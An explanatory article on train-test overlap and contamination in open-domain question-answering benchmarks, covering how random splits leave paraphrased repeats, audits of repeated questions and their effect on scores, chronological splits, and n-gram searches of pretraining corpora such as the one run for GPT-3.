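# Train-test overlap in question-answering benchmarks, and splitting data by date as a defence

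## Question-answering benchmarks and the two ways test material gets into training

Train-test overlap occurs when a system's training data contains material on which it is later tested. It is a problem throughout machine learning, but it is especially hard to detect from outside in question answering, because a system that has memorised an answer word for word gives the same output as one that looked it up or inferred it from other facts. Auditors have found a good deal of overlap in the standard benchmarks. One proposed defence is to split the data by date, so that every test question is later than all the training data.

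A question-answering benchmark consists of questions, reference answers that people have written or approved, and a rule for scoring. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the method as splitting the data into training and test sets, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking models on the test set. Builders use the training set to adjust the model's parameters (the stored numbers that determine its output) until its answers agree with the references. Most benchmarks also set aside a development set, on which builders compare versions and choose settings. Builders should use the test set only once, at the end, or a very few times. If they check every change against the test questions, they will end up choosing changes that happen to suit those questions, even if they never train the model on any of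 them.

Test questions stand in for all the questions that the same kind of people might ask. If a system can answer a fraction p of that larger population, its score on n questions drawn at random estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). On one widely used test set of 3,610 questions, a system that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. But the formula assumes that the system learned nothing from the particular questions drawn. If it did, its score is too high, and a larger test set will not reduce this error because it does not come from sampling.

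### Answering and scoring

Open-domain question answering means answering factual questions on any subject without being given the passage that contains the answer. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) sorts question-answering systems into two kinds. An open-book system searches a collection of documents, usually Wikipedia, and then copies or composes an answer from what it finds. A closed-book system has no documents and answers only from what training stored in its parameters. Train-test overlap can affect both kinds, because an open-book system also has trained parameters and can reproduce a memorised answer regardless of what its search returns.

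The usual score for short answers is exact match. *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, defines this as the percentage of predictions that equal any one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Current practice also ignores capitalization and extra spaces.

Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because of a small difference in wording. In *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues), 25 people marked the answer to "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle" on a Wikipedia page. Six marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs"; others chose longer phrases or found no adequate short answer. Suppose a benchmark's only reference is "to the lungs" and a system outputs "The lungs." The clean-up changes the reference to "to lungs" and the output to "lungs". These strings differ,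 so the system scores 0 even though its answer is correct. If "lungs" were also on the list of references, the same output would score 1. The exact-match score for a whole test set is the average of these zeros and ones.

The strictness of exact match probably favours memorisation a little. A system trained on a near-duplicate of the question may also have seen the annotators' preferred wording, and knowing that wording can itself raise its exact-match score.

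### Where the questions come from

Four datasets recur in research on overlap. Their builders collected them in quite different ways, but all used material that many people had already typed or published.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues built Natural Questions from Google searches of eight words or more that multiple users had issued within a short period. They used simple grammatical patterns to pick out the questions, and kept only those for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. About 50 annotators then marked the passage that answered each question and, where they could, a short answer inside it. The original task supplies the Wikipedia page along with the question. A later open-domain version drops the page and keeps only questions with a short answer of fewer than six tokens (words or pieces of words).

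Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from question-answer pairs written by quiz enthusiasts, which they gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They removed questions of fewer than four tokens, which they found too simple or too vague. They then collected web pages and Wikipedia articles as evidence and kept the 95,956 pairs whose evidence contained the answer; an unfiltered release has 110,495 pairs. If the answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, any alias listed on Wikipedia also counts as correct. For open-domain work, researchers use the unfiltered release and treat its development set as the test set.

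WebQuestions is much smaller. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) says its questions came from a breadth-first search through Google Suggest, which completes half-typed queries. The builders started with "Where was Barack Obama born?", removed the name, or the words before or after it, and queued the suggested completions for the same process. They stopped after a million questions and sent a random 100,000 to crowdworkers, who had to answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. The builders kept only questions for which at least two workers gave the same answer.

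The questions in ELI5 call for explanations instead of names and dates. They come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask things such as how jellyfish manage without brains. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) uses threads up to July 2018 in which both the question and at least one answer had a score of two or more (upvotes minus downvotes), with the highest-voted answer as the reference. The answers average about 130 words. Exact match is useless at that length, so researchers use human judges and ROUGE, a family of measures of how much the wording of two texts overlaps.

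| Dataset | Training | Development | Test | How the builders divided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original | 307,373 | 7,830 | 7,842 | At random, with no two questions identical |
| Natural Questions, open-domain version | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 | At random |
| TriviaQA, open-domain version | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 | At random |
| WebQuestions | 3,778 | Taken from the training set | 2,032 | At random |
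| ELI5 | 237,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | Development and test questions sampled from those with no close match in wording |

### Why a random split leaves repeats

A random split assigns each collected question to training or test by chance. Textbooks recommend it because it makes the two sets similar. When the questions come from the public, the sets end up too similar, because many people ask the same thing in slightly different words.

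Lewis and colleagues list pairs of nearly identical test and training questions from the open-domain version of Natural Questions. The test set has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another test question, "when will the 2018 oscar nominations be announced", appears in the training set with the words in a different order. None of the three short-answer datasets contains an exact duplicate. Comparing strings removes a question only when every character matches, so a changed verb or a different word order was enough to keep both copies in these pairs.

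If a pool holds k wordings of one question and a random split sends 80% of the pool to training, as Joshi and colleagues' split of TriviaQA did, then a wording in the test set has a probability of 0.2 to the power k − 1 of having none of the others in training. At least one of the others is therefore in training 80% of the time with two wordings, 96% with three, and more than 99% with four. So the number of repeats across a random split depends mostly on how many repeats the pool held.

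The way the questions were collected made it almost certain that the pool contained many overlapping questions. Natural Questions included only queries that multiple users had issued, which favours popular questions, and people phrase those in many ways. Google Suggest, another source of questions, offers what other people have typed. Quiz writers return to the same facts, sometimes using different clues. Two TriviaQA questions, for example, have the answer Lindisfarne: one asks for the North Sea island where Saints Aidan and Cuthbert both lived, and the other asks for the English island with Aidan's monastery that shares its name with a folk-rock band.

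Those two island questions are an example of question overlap, where a test question has a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Answer overlap requires only that the test question share its answer with some training question, even if the two ask different things, so every case of question overlap is also a case of answer overlap. A test question about who wrote *Macbeth* has answer overlap with a training question about who wrote *Hamlet*, and a system could get it right by favouring an author who was often the correct answer in training. TriviaQA's 95,956 filtered question-answer pairs share only 40,478 distinct answers, an average of more than two questions per answer, so a random split would almost certainly put many of the same answers in both the training and test sets.

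To limit overlap between training and test questions, Fan and colleagues compared every pair of ELI5 questions by TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight, and sampled the development and test sets only from questions with no close neighbour. This method catches rewordings that keep the distinctive words but misses questions that ask the same thing in different vocabulary. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found many such paraphrases on both sides of the split.

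A random split may work well for estimating how often a search engine's users will get a right answer. Many of the questions a search engine receives tomorrow will be ones it received today, so a test set full of repeats is a fair sample of its traffic. But researchers usually treat a high score as evidence that a system can find or work out answers to questions it has not seen, and repeated questions don't test that ability.

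### Inside the dataset, or inside the pretraining text

In the overlap described so far, a benchmark's test questions repeat questions from its own training set. The benchmark's builders chose both sets, and anyone can download them and, with enough time, find every repeat by hand.

Language models created another way for test material to get into training. A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and then usually tunes it on smaller sets of examples. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that the designer of an evaluation used to specify both the training set and the test set. Now developers choose their own training data, often without releasing it, and evaluation designers choose only the test set. As a result, both may be unaware of what the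 training and test data have in common.

Zhang and colleagues describe several ways test material gets into training data. Designers publish their test sets on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers may collect them along with other web text. A test may also be built from material that was already public. When someone evaluates a commercial model by sending it test questions, the company may store the questions and train a later model on them.

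Contamination is the presence in training data of test questions, their answers or equivalent material. Equivalent material includes semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item in different words. Contamination can occur without anyone copying the benchmark itself, because TriviaQA's questions were on quiz websites, and ELI5's on Reddit, before anyone made datasets of them. When gathering supporting documents for TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues excluded the trivia sites they had used, along with any page that had "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address. Fan and colleagues excluded Reddit when gathering documents for ELI5. Text gathered for pretraining has no such exclusions unless the developer adds them.

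The line between fair knowledge and contamination is not always obvious. A closed-book system can answer who won the first Nobel Prize in physics only if some training text stated it, and learning such a fact from an encyclopedia is fair. If a training page prints the test question with its answer, however, the model can score by reproducing the memorized pair, which is contamination. A quiz page that rewords the same question falls between these cases but is closer to contamination.

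Test material can get into training in both ways in a single experiment. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports sampling 10,444 ELI5 questions for training and 1,056 for testing. Test questions in such a sample may be paraphrases of training questions, and recent web text used for pretraining may also include the original threads.

### Which date answers which route

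To guard against repeats inside a dataset, a chronological split divides it at a date within the period it covers. Questions from before that date go into the training set and later ones into the test set. Two people who asked the same thing in the same week therefore end up on the same side, unless the boundary falls between them. The split works less well for questions that people ask in much the same words every year, such as when the Oscar nominations come out, even though the right answer changes.

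Splitting a dataset by date protects against contamination of the pretraining text only if the split falls after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. ELI5 ends in July 2018, so a model pretrained on web text from 2020 could have been trained on both halves of any split. The test questions have to come from after the cutoff, and so does the information that answers them. It therefore helps to distinguish the question date, when someone asked the question, from the knowledge date, when the information that answers it was first published. A question written today about a battle in 1942 has a new question date but a very old knowledge date, and the training data may well include the same question in other words. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about new test sets derived from old Wikipedia text.

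A boundary at the model's training cutoff does not replace the one between tuning and test questions. If a team divides post-cutoff questions at random into a tuning set and a test set, the test set will again contain repeats from the tuning set. Zhang and colleagues consider test sets with data from after a model's cutoff good practice but only a partial remedy, because developers keep releasing models trained on more recent data, and questions that were new to one model may be in the training text of the next. Designers can add new questions at intervals, at some cost, but then scores from different years come from different tests.

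## Measuring how many test questions repeat training questions, and what they add to the score

Lewis and colleagues counted the repeated questions in the open-domain versions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, then scored several well-known systems separately on those questions and on the rest. Other benchmark builders can copy the method, since it requires only a public training set, a few annotators and each system's answers to the test questions. The systems date from around 2020, and each was a pretrained model that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the benchmark's own training set, so not all of the results carry over to the models people use now.

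### Counting shared answers, then repeated questions

Lewis and colleagues counted answer overlap automatically. They normalized every reference answer as exact-match scoring does, then counted a test question as overlapping if any of its reference answers matched any reference answer to a training question. The overlapping share of test questions was 63.6% for Natural Questions, 71.7% for TriviaQA and 57.9% for WebQuestions.

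TriviaQA's figure is probably higher partly because it accepts more aliases for each answer, and every alias is another chance of a match. Its questions have 13.7 reference answers each on average, compared with 2.4 in WebQuestions and 1.2 in Natural Questions. Two questions can also share an answer without being related. A random sample of shared answers in Natural Questions includes the quarterback Phil Simms, but also the number 8, which could answer thousands of unrelated questions.

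Repeated questions are harder to count, because rules and paraphrase classifiers miss some repeats and wrongly flag other pairs. Lewis and colleagues had people judge the pairs instead. Comparing 1,000 test questions with all 79,168 training questions in Natural Questions would have meant reading 79 million pairs, so they first selected candidates by answer. For each test question, they collected the training questions whose reference answer matched the test question's, contained it or was contained in it, as "Paris, France" contains "Paris". If more than 50 qualified, they kept the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. If none qualified, they counted the test question as new without showing it to an annotator. Three expert annotators read the remaining lists and marked whether any training question was a paraphrase with the same answer.

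The annotators labelled 1,000 randomly chosen test questions from each dataset. On a sample of 100 that two people labelled independently, they agreed 93% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator answers yes. Kappa was 0.85, which implies that p_e was about 53%. The observed rate was 85% of the way from p_e to perfect agreement, which is good for a judgement about paraphrase.

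In Natural Questions, 32.5% of test questions repeated a training question, compared with 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. With 1,000 labels, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Repeated test questions in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 duplicates each in the training data.

| Dataset | Training question | Test question | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
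| Natural Questions | who does april marry in parks and rec | who does april end up with on parks and rec | Andy |
| Natural Questions | conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru | who led the conquest of the incas in south america | Francisco Pizarro |
| TriviaQA | what does a hygrometer measure? | What is measured by a Hygrometer? | Humidity |
| TriviaQA | which actor is the husband of sinead cusack? | Actress Sinead Cusack is married to which 'Oscar' winning actor? | Jeremy Irons |
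| WebQuestions | what currency to take to side turkey? | what money to take to turkey? | Turkish lira |
| WebQuestions | when did the mets win the pennant? | when's the last time the mets won the world series? | 1986 World Series |

Most repeats are as easy to spot as the hygrometer pair. Lewis and colleagues looked closely at 100 of them and found that 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 required more understanding, as the two Lindisfarne questions do.

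The two Mets questions are not strictly paraphrases, because a pennant is a league title and the Mets have won it in years when they lost the World Series. But the dataset gives both questions the same answer, so a system that had memorised the training question and its answer would still get the test question right, which is the kind of advantage the audit was meant to detect.

The procedure also misses repeats whose answers look different, and Lewis and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Liu and colleagues found two questions about where Dolly Parton grew up, one with the answer "Tennessee" and the other with "Sevierville", a town in Tennessee. Annotators would never see that pair if questions were matched by answer. Such omissions hardly affect estimates of what repeats add to a score, because a system that had memorised one of those answers would fail exact match on the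 other.

### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues divided the test questions into three groups: repeated questions (question overlap), new questions whose answers appear in the training data (answer overlap only), and new questions whose answers do not (no overlap).

They then calculated exact match for each group. The table gives the results for Natural Questions.

| System | How it answers | All | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
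|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Reads 100 retrieved passages together and writes an answer | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | Writes an answer from retrieved passages, with search and writing trained jointly | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | Copies a phrase from a retrieved passage | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | Closed-book, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
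| BART | Closed-book, under half a billion parameters | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup by embedding | Copies the answer to the nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookup by TF-IDF | Copies the answer to the nearest training question | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

Lewis and colleagues built the two lookup programs as baselines, to measure how well a program could score by copying alone. Each finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns its answer. One measures similarity by TF-IDF, and the other by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to questions so that similar questions get similar lists. Neither can give an answer that is not in the training set, so both score zero in the last column. They score below 100 on the repeated questions, presumably because the nearest training question is sometimes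 about the right film but the wrong character.

On repeated questions, the embedding lookup does as well as DPR, which can search all of Wikipedia. It scores slightly higher on the repeated questions in TriviaQA (81.5 against 80.4) and clearly higher on those in WebQuestions (78.8 against 74.1).

It would be fairer to call the embedding lookup and BART level, although Lewis and colleagues stress that the lookup wins overall. The lookup leads by 0.2 points on Natural Questions, which is well within sampling error, and by 28.9 to 26.7 on TriviaQA, but BART leads by 27.4 to 26.4 on WebQuestions. This is still a poor result for BART, a large neural network, because the lookup only copies answers.

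### What each group adds to the total

A system's total is the average of its scores on the three groups, weighted by how many questions each group holds:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

In Natural Questions, 32.5% of test questions repeat a training question. Another 31.1% (63.6 minus 32.5) share only an answer with the training set, and the remaining 36.4% have no overlap. Multiplying each group's share of the test set by a model's score on that group gives the points the group adds to the model's overall score.

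| Group | Share | Fusion-in-Decoder score | Points | BART score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question overlap | 32.5% | 71.3 | 23.2 | 67.6 | 22.0 |
| Answer overlap only | 31.1% | 48.3 | 15.0 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| No overlap | 36.4% | 34.5 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sum, rounded after adding | 100% | | 50.8 | | 25.4 |
| Reported total | | | 51.4 | | 26.5 |

The two systems earn almost the same number of points from repeated questions, so nearly all of Fusion-in-Decoder's 25-point lead over BART comes from the other two groups. BART earns 86% of its points from repeated questions, so its overall score mostly measures how well it memorised the training set.

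The sums fall a little short of the reported totals because the annotators labelled only 1,000 of the 3,610 test questions for question overlap. The share of repeats and the scores on them are therefore estimates, while the totals come from the whole test set. The sums are too low for all seven systems in the Natural Questions table, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few repeats. Raising the share of repeats from 32.5% to 35%, and shrinking the answer-overlap group by the same amount, brings five of the seven sums within half a point of the reported totals. On TriviaQA the error seems to be in the opposite direction, since BART's three parts add up to 29.0 and its reported total is 26.7.

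Inflation is the difference between the score a system got and the score it would have got on the same questions if the training set had held no repeats. The 23 points don't measure this, because Fusion-in-Decoder would surely have answered some of the repeated questions correctly anyway. Estimating how many requires using its score on another group of questions. If it had done only as well on the repeated questions as on those with answer overlap only, its total would drop by 0.325 × (71.3 − 48.3), or about 7.5 points. If it had done as badly on everything as on the no-overlap questions, the drop would be about 16 points. The same calculations for BART give drops of 19 and 25 points.

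Familiarity with an answer counts as fair in the smaller estimates. That seems reasonable up to a point, since someone who learned from past quizzes that certain authors come up often has learned something useful. But both estimates depend on the borrowed questions being as difficult as the repeated ones.

### Whether repeated questions are simply easier

There is good reason to doubt that assumption, because people often ask the same questions about popular films, big sporting events and famous people, and Wikipedia has more text about those than about obscure subjects. A system might therefore do well on such questions even if its training data contained no copies of them. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer in the no-overlap group, which would make that group harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. This weakens the 16-point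 estimate in particular. The 7.5-point estimate is safer because it compares two groups that both have answers from the training list.

T5-11B beats Fusion-in-Decoder by 6 points on repeated questions but loses to it by 25 on no-overlap questions. This is some evidence that repeated questions aren't just easier for every system, since the better system should then have stayed ahead on both groups. But the change in rank alone isn't conclusive. Closed-book models such as T5-11B might do best on famous facts, which appear most often in their pretraining text, and repeated questions might be mostly about those facts.

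Liu and colleagues sorted test questions by what was new in them. They broke each question into a question word, a verb, any names that have Wikipedia pages, and whatever remained. They treated a test question as a possible repeat if a single training question contained all its parts, a new combination if the parts all appeared in training but never together, and a new-entity question if it contained a name that no training question had. For example, "when is the next scandal episode coming out" is a new combination, because the training set asks the same thing about a different series, *Fairy Tail*. Software made the first assignment and four expert annotators checked it. They left out doubtful cases, which removed about 30% of the Natural Questions test set, and accepted only superficial paraphrases as repeats.

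On Natural Questions, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 78.9 on repeats, 47.7 on new-entity questions and 40.0 on new combinations. The low score on new combinations counts against the idea that fame makes questions easy, because those questions are about names that appear in training. The closed-book models scored lower on new entities than on new combinations, but only by 5 points for T5-11B and 2.5 for BART. Both scored more than 60 points higher on repeats than on new combinations, so even for these models, familiar subject matter seems to explain little of the higher scores on repeats.

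Liu and colleagues then tested some specific reasons why repeated questions might be easier. They replaced the names in each question with a placeholder to get its pattern, such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]". Fusion-in-Decoder did better on common patterns than on rare ones. But common patterns were about equally frequent in all three groups, so they cannot explain the gap.

Among new combinations, the open-book systems did worse on questions about the names that appeared most often in training questions, which is the opposite of what the objection implies. Many of these names were countries, and a search for a country returns plenty of relevant passages that contain plausible wrong answers. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, for example, Fusion-in-Decoder answered 2.2 million, which was the number of farms. Questions about the US are also often ambiguous because the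 answer, such as a salary or a population, depends on the year.

Search results further support the objection. The top 20 passages from DPR's search component included the answer for 89.5% of repeated questions, but for only about 75% of either kind of new question. The answers to repeated questions may just be easier to find. But the search component was also trained on the training questions, so its higher success rate on repeated questions could be another effect of the overlap.

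An experiment by Liu and colleagues lets us estimate how much of the gap comes from search. They gave Fusion-in-Decoder one passage that contained the answer and filled the other places with random passages. The model then scored 74.3 on repeats, 54.0 on new-entity questions and 46.1 on new combinations. The gap between repeats and new combinations shrank from 39 points to 28, and the gap between repeats and new-entity questions shrank from 31 to 20. So search accounts for roughly 11 points of each gap, and most of the difference remains even when every question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

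The same experiment shows that Fusion-in-Decoder did not reproduce memorised answers. When all its passages were random, its score on repeated questions fell from 78.9 to 5.1. A system that recognised the question and returned a stored answer would have kept most of its score. If training on a near-duplicate helps Fusion-in-Decoder, it must mainly help it choose the right phrase from passages that contain it.

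*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2021) examined BART's answers to the WebQuestions test set. Of the 609 answers BART got right, 604 also appeared as answers in the training set, and the other five combined words from training answers with words from the question. Counting wrong answers too, 88.5% of BART's answers appeared in the training set, although only 59.3% of the test set's correct answers did.

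Wang and colleagues also tried BART on SQuAD, where they found only 24.0% answer overlap and 1.0% question overlap. It scored 1.5%, compared with 23% to 30% on the three benchmarks with many repeats. Overlap is probably not the only reason for the difference. SQuAD's questions are about details of particular passages, and many would be hard for anyone without the passage. BART also lacked most of the facts. When Wang and colleagues blanked out the answers in the SQuAD passages and had BART fill them in, it restored 2.2%. Further training on all the passages raised that to only 2.7%, and the closed-book score from 1.5% to 1.8%.

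All these comparisons set one group of test questions against another, and the groups may differ in difficulty. Removing the repeats from training and keeping the test questions fixed avoids this problem. Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, did something close to this with two datasets related to those above, FreebaseQA (drawn largely from trivia questions) and WebQuestionsSP (a version of WebQuestions). They discarded every training question whose answer was also the answer to a development or test question. The score of their model, which combines a language model with a memory of database facts, fell from 63.3 to 56.5 on FreebaseQA and from 56.1 to 40.7 on WebQuestionsSP. A simpler model without the fact memory fell from 53.4 to 45.8 on FreebaseQA.

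Those drops of 7 to 15 points are probably larger than the inflation from repeated questions. The filter removed many questions that only shared an answer with the test set, and it cut the training sets by more than half, from 20,358 questions to 9,144 in FreebaseQA and from 2,798 to 1,348 in WebQuestionsSP. Losing that much training data would probably lower any model's score. Verga and colleagues could have measured this effect by training another copy of each model on a random subset of the same size, but they reported no such run. Even so, the drops cannot be due to repeated questions being easier, because the test questions were the same before and after filtering.

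The evidence supports a large effect of repeated questions on BART's score, close to the 19 points from the more cautious calculation. The effect on Fusion-in-Decoder's score is much smaller. Its 7.5 points include some advantage from easier searches, which may or may not be due to repeats, so the true inflation could well be lower.

### Long answers, where the gap almost disappears

ELI5 has more repeated questions than any of the short-answer datasets, but they barely raise the measured score. Krishna and colleagues took 300 questions from its validation (development) set and retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each. Three crowdworkers rated every pair as unrelated, similar in topic, or approximately the same question, and the researchers checked the ratings by hand. For 81% of the 300 questions, at least one of the seven was approximately the same question. All 300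 had at least one training question on a similar topic.

This 81% is not directly comparable with the 32.5% for Natural Questions. ELI5 answers are whole paragraphs, so the raters could not require the answers to match, and "approximately the same" is a looser standard. Agreement among the raters was also much lower. Fleiss's kappa, which allows for more than two raters, was 0.29. On the other hand, the raters saw only seven training questions per validation question, and the rest may have included paraphrases.

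Krishna and colleagues also used an automatic classifier trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora. It found paraphrases for only 46% of the same 300 questions, far fewer than people did, and for 43.6% of the full validation set of 1,507. They reported that it often rejected real paraphrases that had different words or sentence structure. Used alone, this classifier would miss more than two in five of the repeated questions that people found.

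Krishna and colleagues then compared their own system's scores on the two groups. With the classifier's labels, its answers got a ROUGE-L of 24.6 on repeated questions and 24.2 on the rest. (ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that two texts share.) With the human labels, they got 24.3 on repeated questions and 24.8 on the others, though the second group had only 53 questions. Retrieval differed more, with the system's first choice of Wikipedia article being right for 17.0% of the questions that the classifier labelled as repeats and 10.4% of the others.

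ROUGE-L is too weak a measure to show that repeats did the system no good. Copying out the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation set, more than two published systems that searched for documents and wrote answers. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.4, while the longest of the human answers to each question averaged 21.2. When people compared the two, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. A measure that ranks the system above human writers whom readers clearly prefer could easily miss an improvement due to memorisation.

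The system also seems to have relied on what it had learned in training. When Krishna and colleagues replaced its retrieved passages with random ones, its ROUGE-L went from 24.4 to 24.2, and human judges had trouble choosing between the two sets of answers. The researchers attribute this partly to repeated questions, which let a system answer without consulting any documents. Fusion-in-Decoder's score, by contrast, collapsed with random passages, although the weakness of ROUGE-L must account for some of the difference.

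Krishna and colleagues recommend repairing such a dataset by re-splitting all its questions, because deleting repeats from the test set would leave too few. They suggest either searching for paraphrases and having people confirm them, or holding out an entire subject, such as sport, for testing.

### When models stopped training on the benchmark

By the time Lewis and colleagues published their audit in conference proceedings in April 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 was already answering the same benchmarks without fine-tuning. Developers who use a model this way write a prompt, often with a few worked examples, and leave the model's parameters unchanged. The model never has to learn a benchmark's list of answers, so readers can no longer infer anything about its score just from the fact that 32.5% of the Natural Questions test set repeats the training set.

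However, repeated questions can still reach the model through the prompt. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) put 64 training questions and their answers in GPT-3's prompt before each test question from Natural Questions. GPT-3 scored 28.6 when these examples were chosen at random, and up to 41.6 when they were the training questions most similar to the test question. Copying the answer to the most similar training question, without using GPT-3, scored 24.0.

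The study was meant to find better ways of choosing examples, and it did not separate repeated questions from new ones. Some of the gain probably comes from examples that show what kind of answer to give. But for the question of which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan were modelled on, the examples included a near-copy with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 correctly answered "The Persian gardens", whereas with random examples it had answered Shalimar. A 40-point rise in accuracy on the repeated third of the test set, with no change on the rest, would be enough to produce the whole 13-point gain. Anyone who selects examples by similarity should therefore first remove paraphrases of the test questions from the pool.

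The larger change is that the training set now includes pretraining text. Verga and colleagues pointed out that T5's pretraining text contained many of the sources that TriviaQA's builders had taken their questions from. Early checks of large question collections did not always find worrying overlap. *CCQA* (2021) describes a collection of about 130 million question-answer pairs from the web, meant for pretraining. Its questions shared fewer eight-word sequences with the benchmarks' test questions than the benchmarks' own training sets did. But this check counts only word-for-word matches, and most of the repeats that Lewis and colleagues found differed by at least one word.

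A large enough collection of questions is likely to contain paraphrases of test questions simply because of its size. *PAQ* (2021) presents 65 million machine-generated question-answer pairs and RePAQ, a system that answers a question by finding the closest one in that collection. About 9% of the test questions appear in the collection word for word. When RePAQ answers correctly, the question it found is a paraphrase of the test question 89% of the time. Liu and colleagues measured RePAQ's score on Natural Questions at 47.3, higher than RAG's 44.5, even though RAG searches Wikipedia itself. A web-sized pretraining dataset probably contains paraphrases of many common questions too.

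Lewis and colleagues' procedure requires listing, for each test question, the training questions that have a similar answer. Outside auditors cannot do this if a model's developer keeps the pretraining text private. Even with access to the text, they would have to search billions of pages for material that is often not phrased as a question.

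## Searching a language model's training corpus for test questions

The usual way to look for test questions in a pretraining corpus is to search for strings of words that appear in both. This needs no annotators and works on trillions of words, but it finds copies much more easily than paraphrases. The results also depend heavily on how long a shared string must be to count as a match.

### Cutting a question into runs of words

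Software first puts the test items and the corpus into a common form, usually by converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation. It then lists every run of n consecutive words, called an n-gram, in each test item. An item of L words contains L − n + 1 of them. An item counts as contaminated, or "dirty", if any of its n-grams appears in the corpus, though some rules require a large enough share of them to appear. All other items count as clean, and the developer recalculates the model's score on those alone.

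Suppose a fraction d of the items is dirty, and the model scores s_d on those and s_c on the clean ones. Its total score S then exceeds the clean score by

S − s_c = d(s_d − s_c)

The estimated inflation is the model's score on all items minus its score on the clean ones. If 20% of items are dirty, meaning they were found in the training corpus, and a model scores 70 on those and 60 on the rest, its overall score is 62 and the estimated inflation is 2 points. As with repeated questions inside a dataset, the estimate is wrong if the dirty items are easier for reasons other than the overlap.

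The pages an n-gram search finds depend on n, the number of consecutive words that must match. The Natural Questions test set includes "who plays max voice in a goofy movie". If the corpus has a question page with "who does max voice in a goofy movie" and its answer, and a film review that praises "the songs in A Goofy Movie", then, ignoring case, the question page shares six consecutive words with the test question and the review shares four. The search finds both pages when n is four or less, only the question page when n is five or six, and neither when n is seven or more.

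| n | Runs in the test question | Runs found on the question page | Runs found in the review | Verdict if one match is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Dirty, and the harmless review alone would be enough |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Dirty, because of the question page |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Clean |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No runs to search for |

With n = 8, the only run is the whole question, so changing "plays" to "does" hides the repeat. A run of six words works here, but in a long exam question it could easily be a stock phrase. Many developers use n = 13, which suits long questions, but short ones then need a special rule, such as searching for the whole question.

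### What the search for GPT-3 matched

OpenAI ran an early search of this kind for GPT-3 in 2020. Its researchers had tried to clean the corpus before training by deleting every 13-word match with a benchmark, along with 200 characters on either side. A bug left some matches in, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the remaining overlap. They searched for matches of 8 to 13 words, depending on the length of a benchmark's items, and labelled an item "dirty" if it had a single match anywhere in the corpus.

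The search flagged 99% of the items in QuAC, 94% in SQuAD2 and 93% in DROP, all reading-comprehension benchmarks. When the researchers inspected matches by hand, they found the source passage in the training data every time, but never the questions and answers. These benchmarks include the passage in the prompt anyway. A model trained on the passage gains some background, but it cannot have memorised answers to questions that were not in its training data, so it still has to work them out.

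Too few clean items remained for rescoring to be useful. QuAC had 38 clean items out of 7,353, and GPT-3 scored 54.1 on them compared with 44.3 overall. On DROP's 638 clean items, it scored 29.5 compared with 36.5 overall. Taken literally, these results would mean that contamination lowered GPT-3's score by about ten points on QuAC and raised it by seven on DROP. An auditor can avoid this shortage of clean items by searching for the question and answer separately from the passage.

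The short-answer benchmarks come without passages, so their figures are easier to interpret.

| Benchmark | n | Items | Dirty items | Score on dirty items | Score on clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 11 | 3,610 | 52 | 32.7 | 29.8 |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7,993 | 1,390 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| WebQuestions | 8 | 2,032 | 428 | 41.6 | 41.5 |

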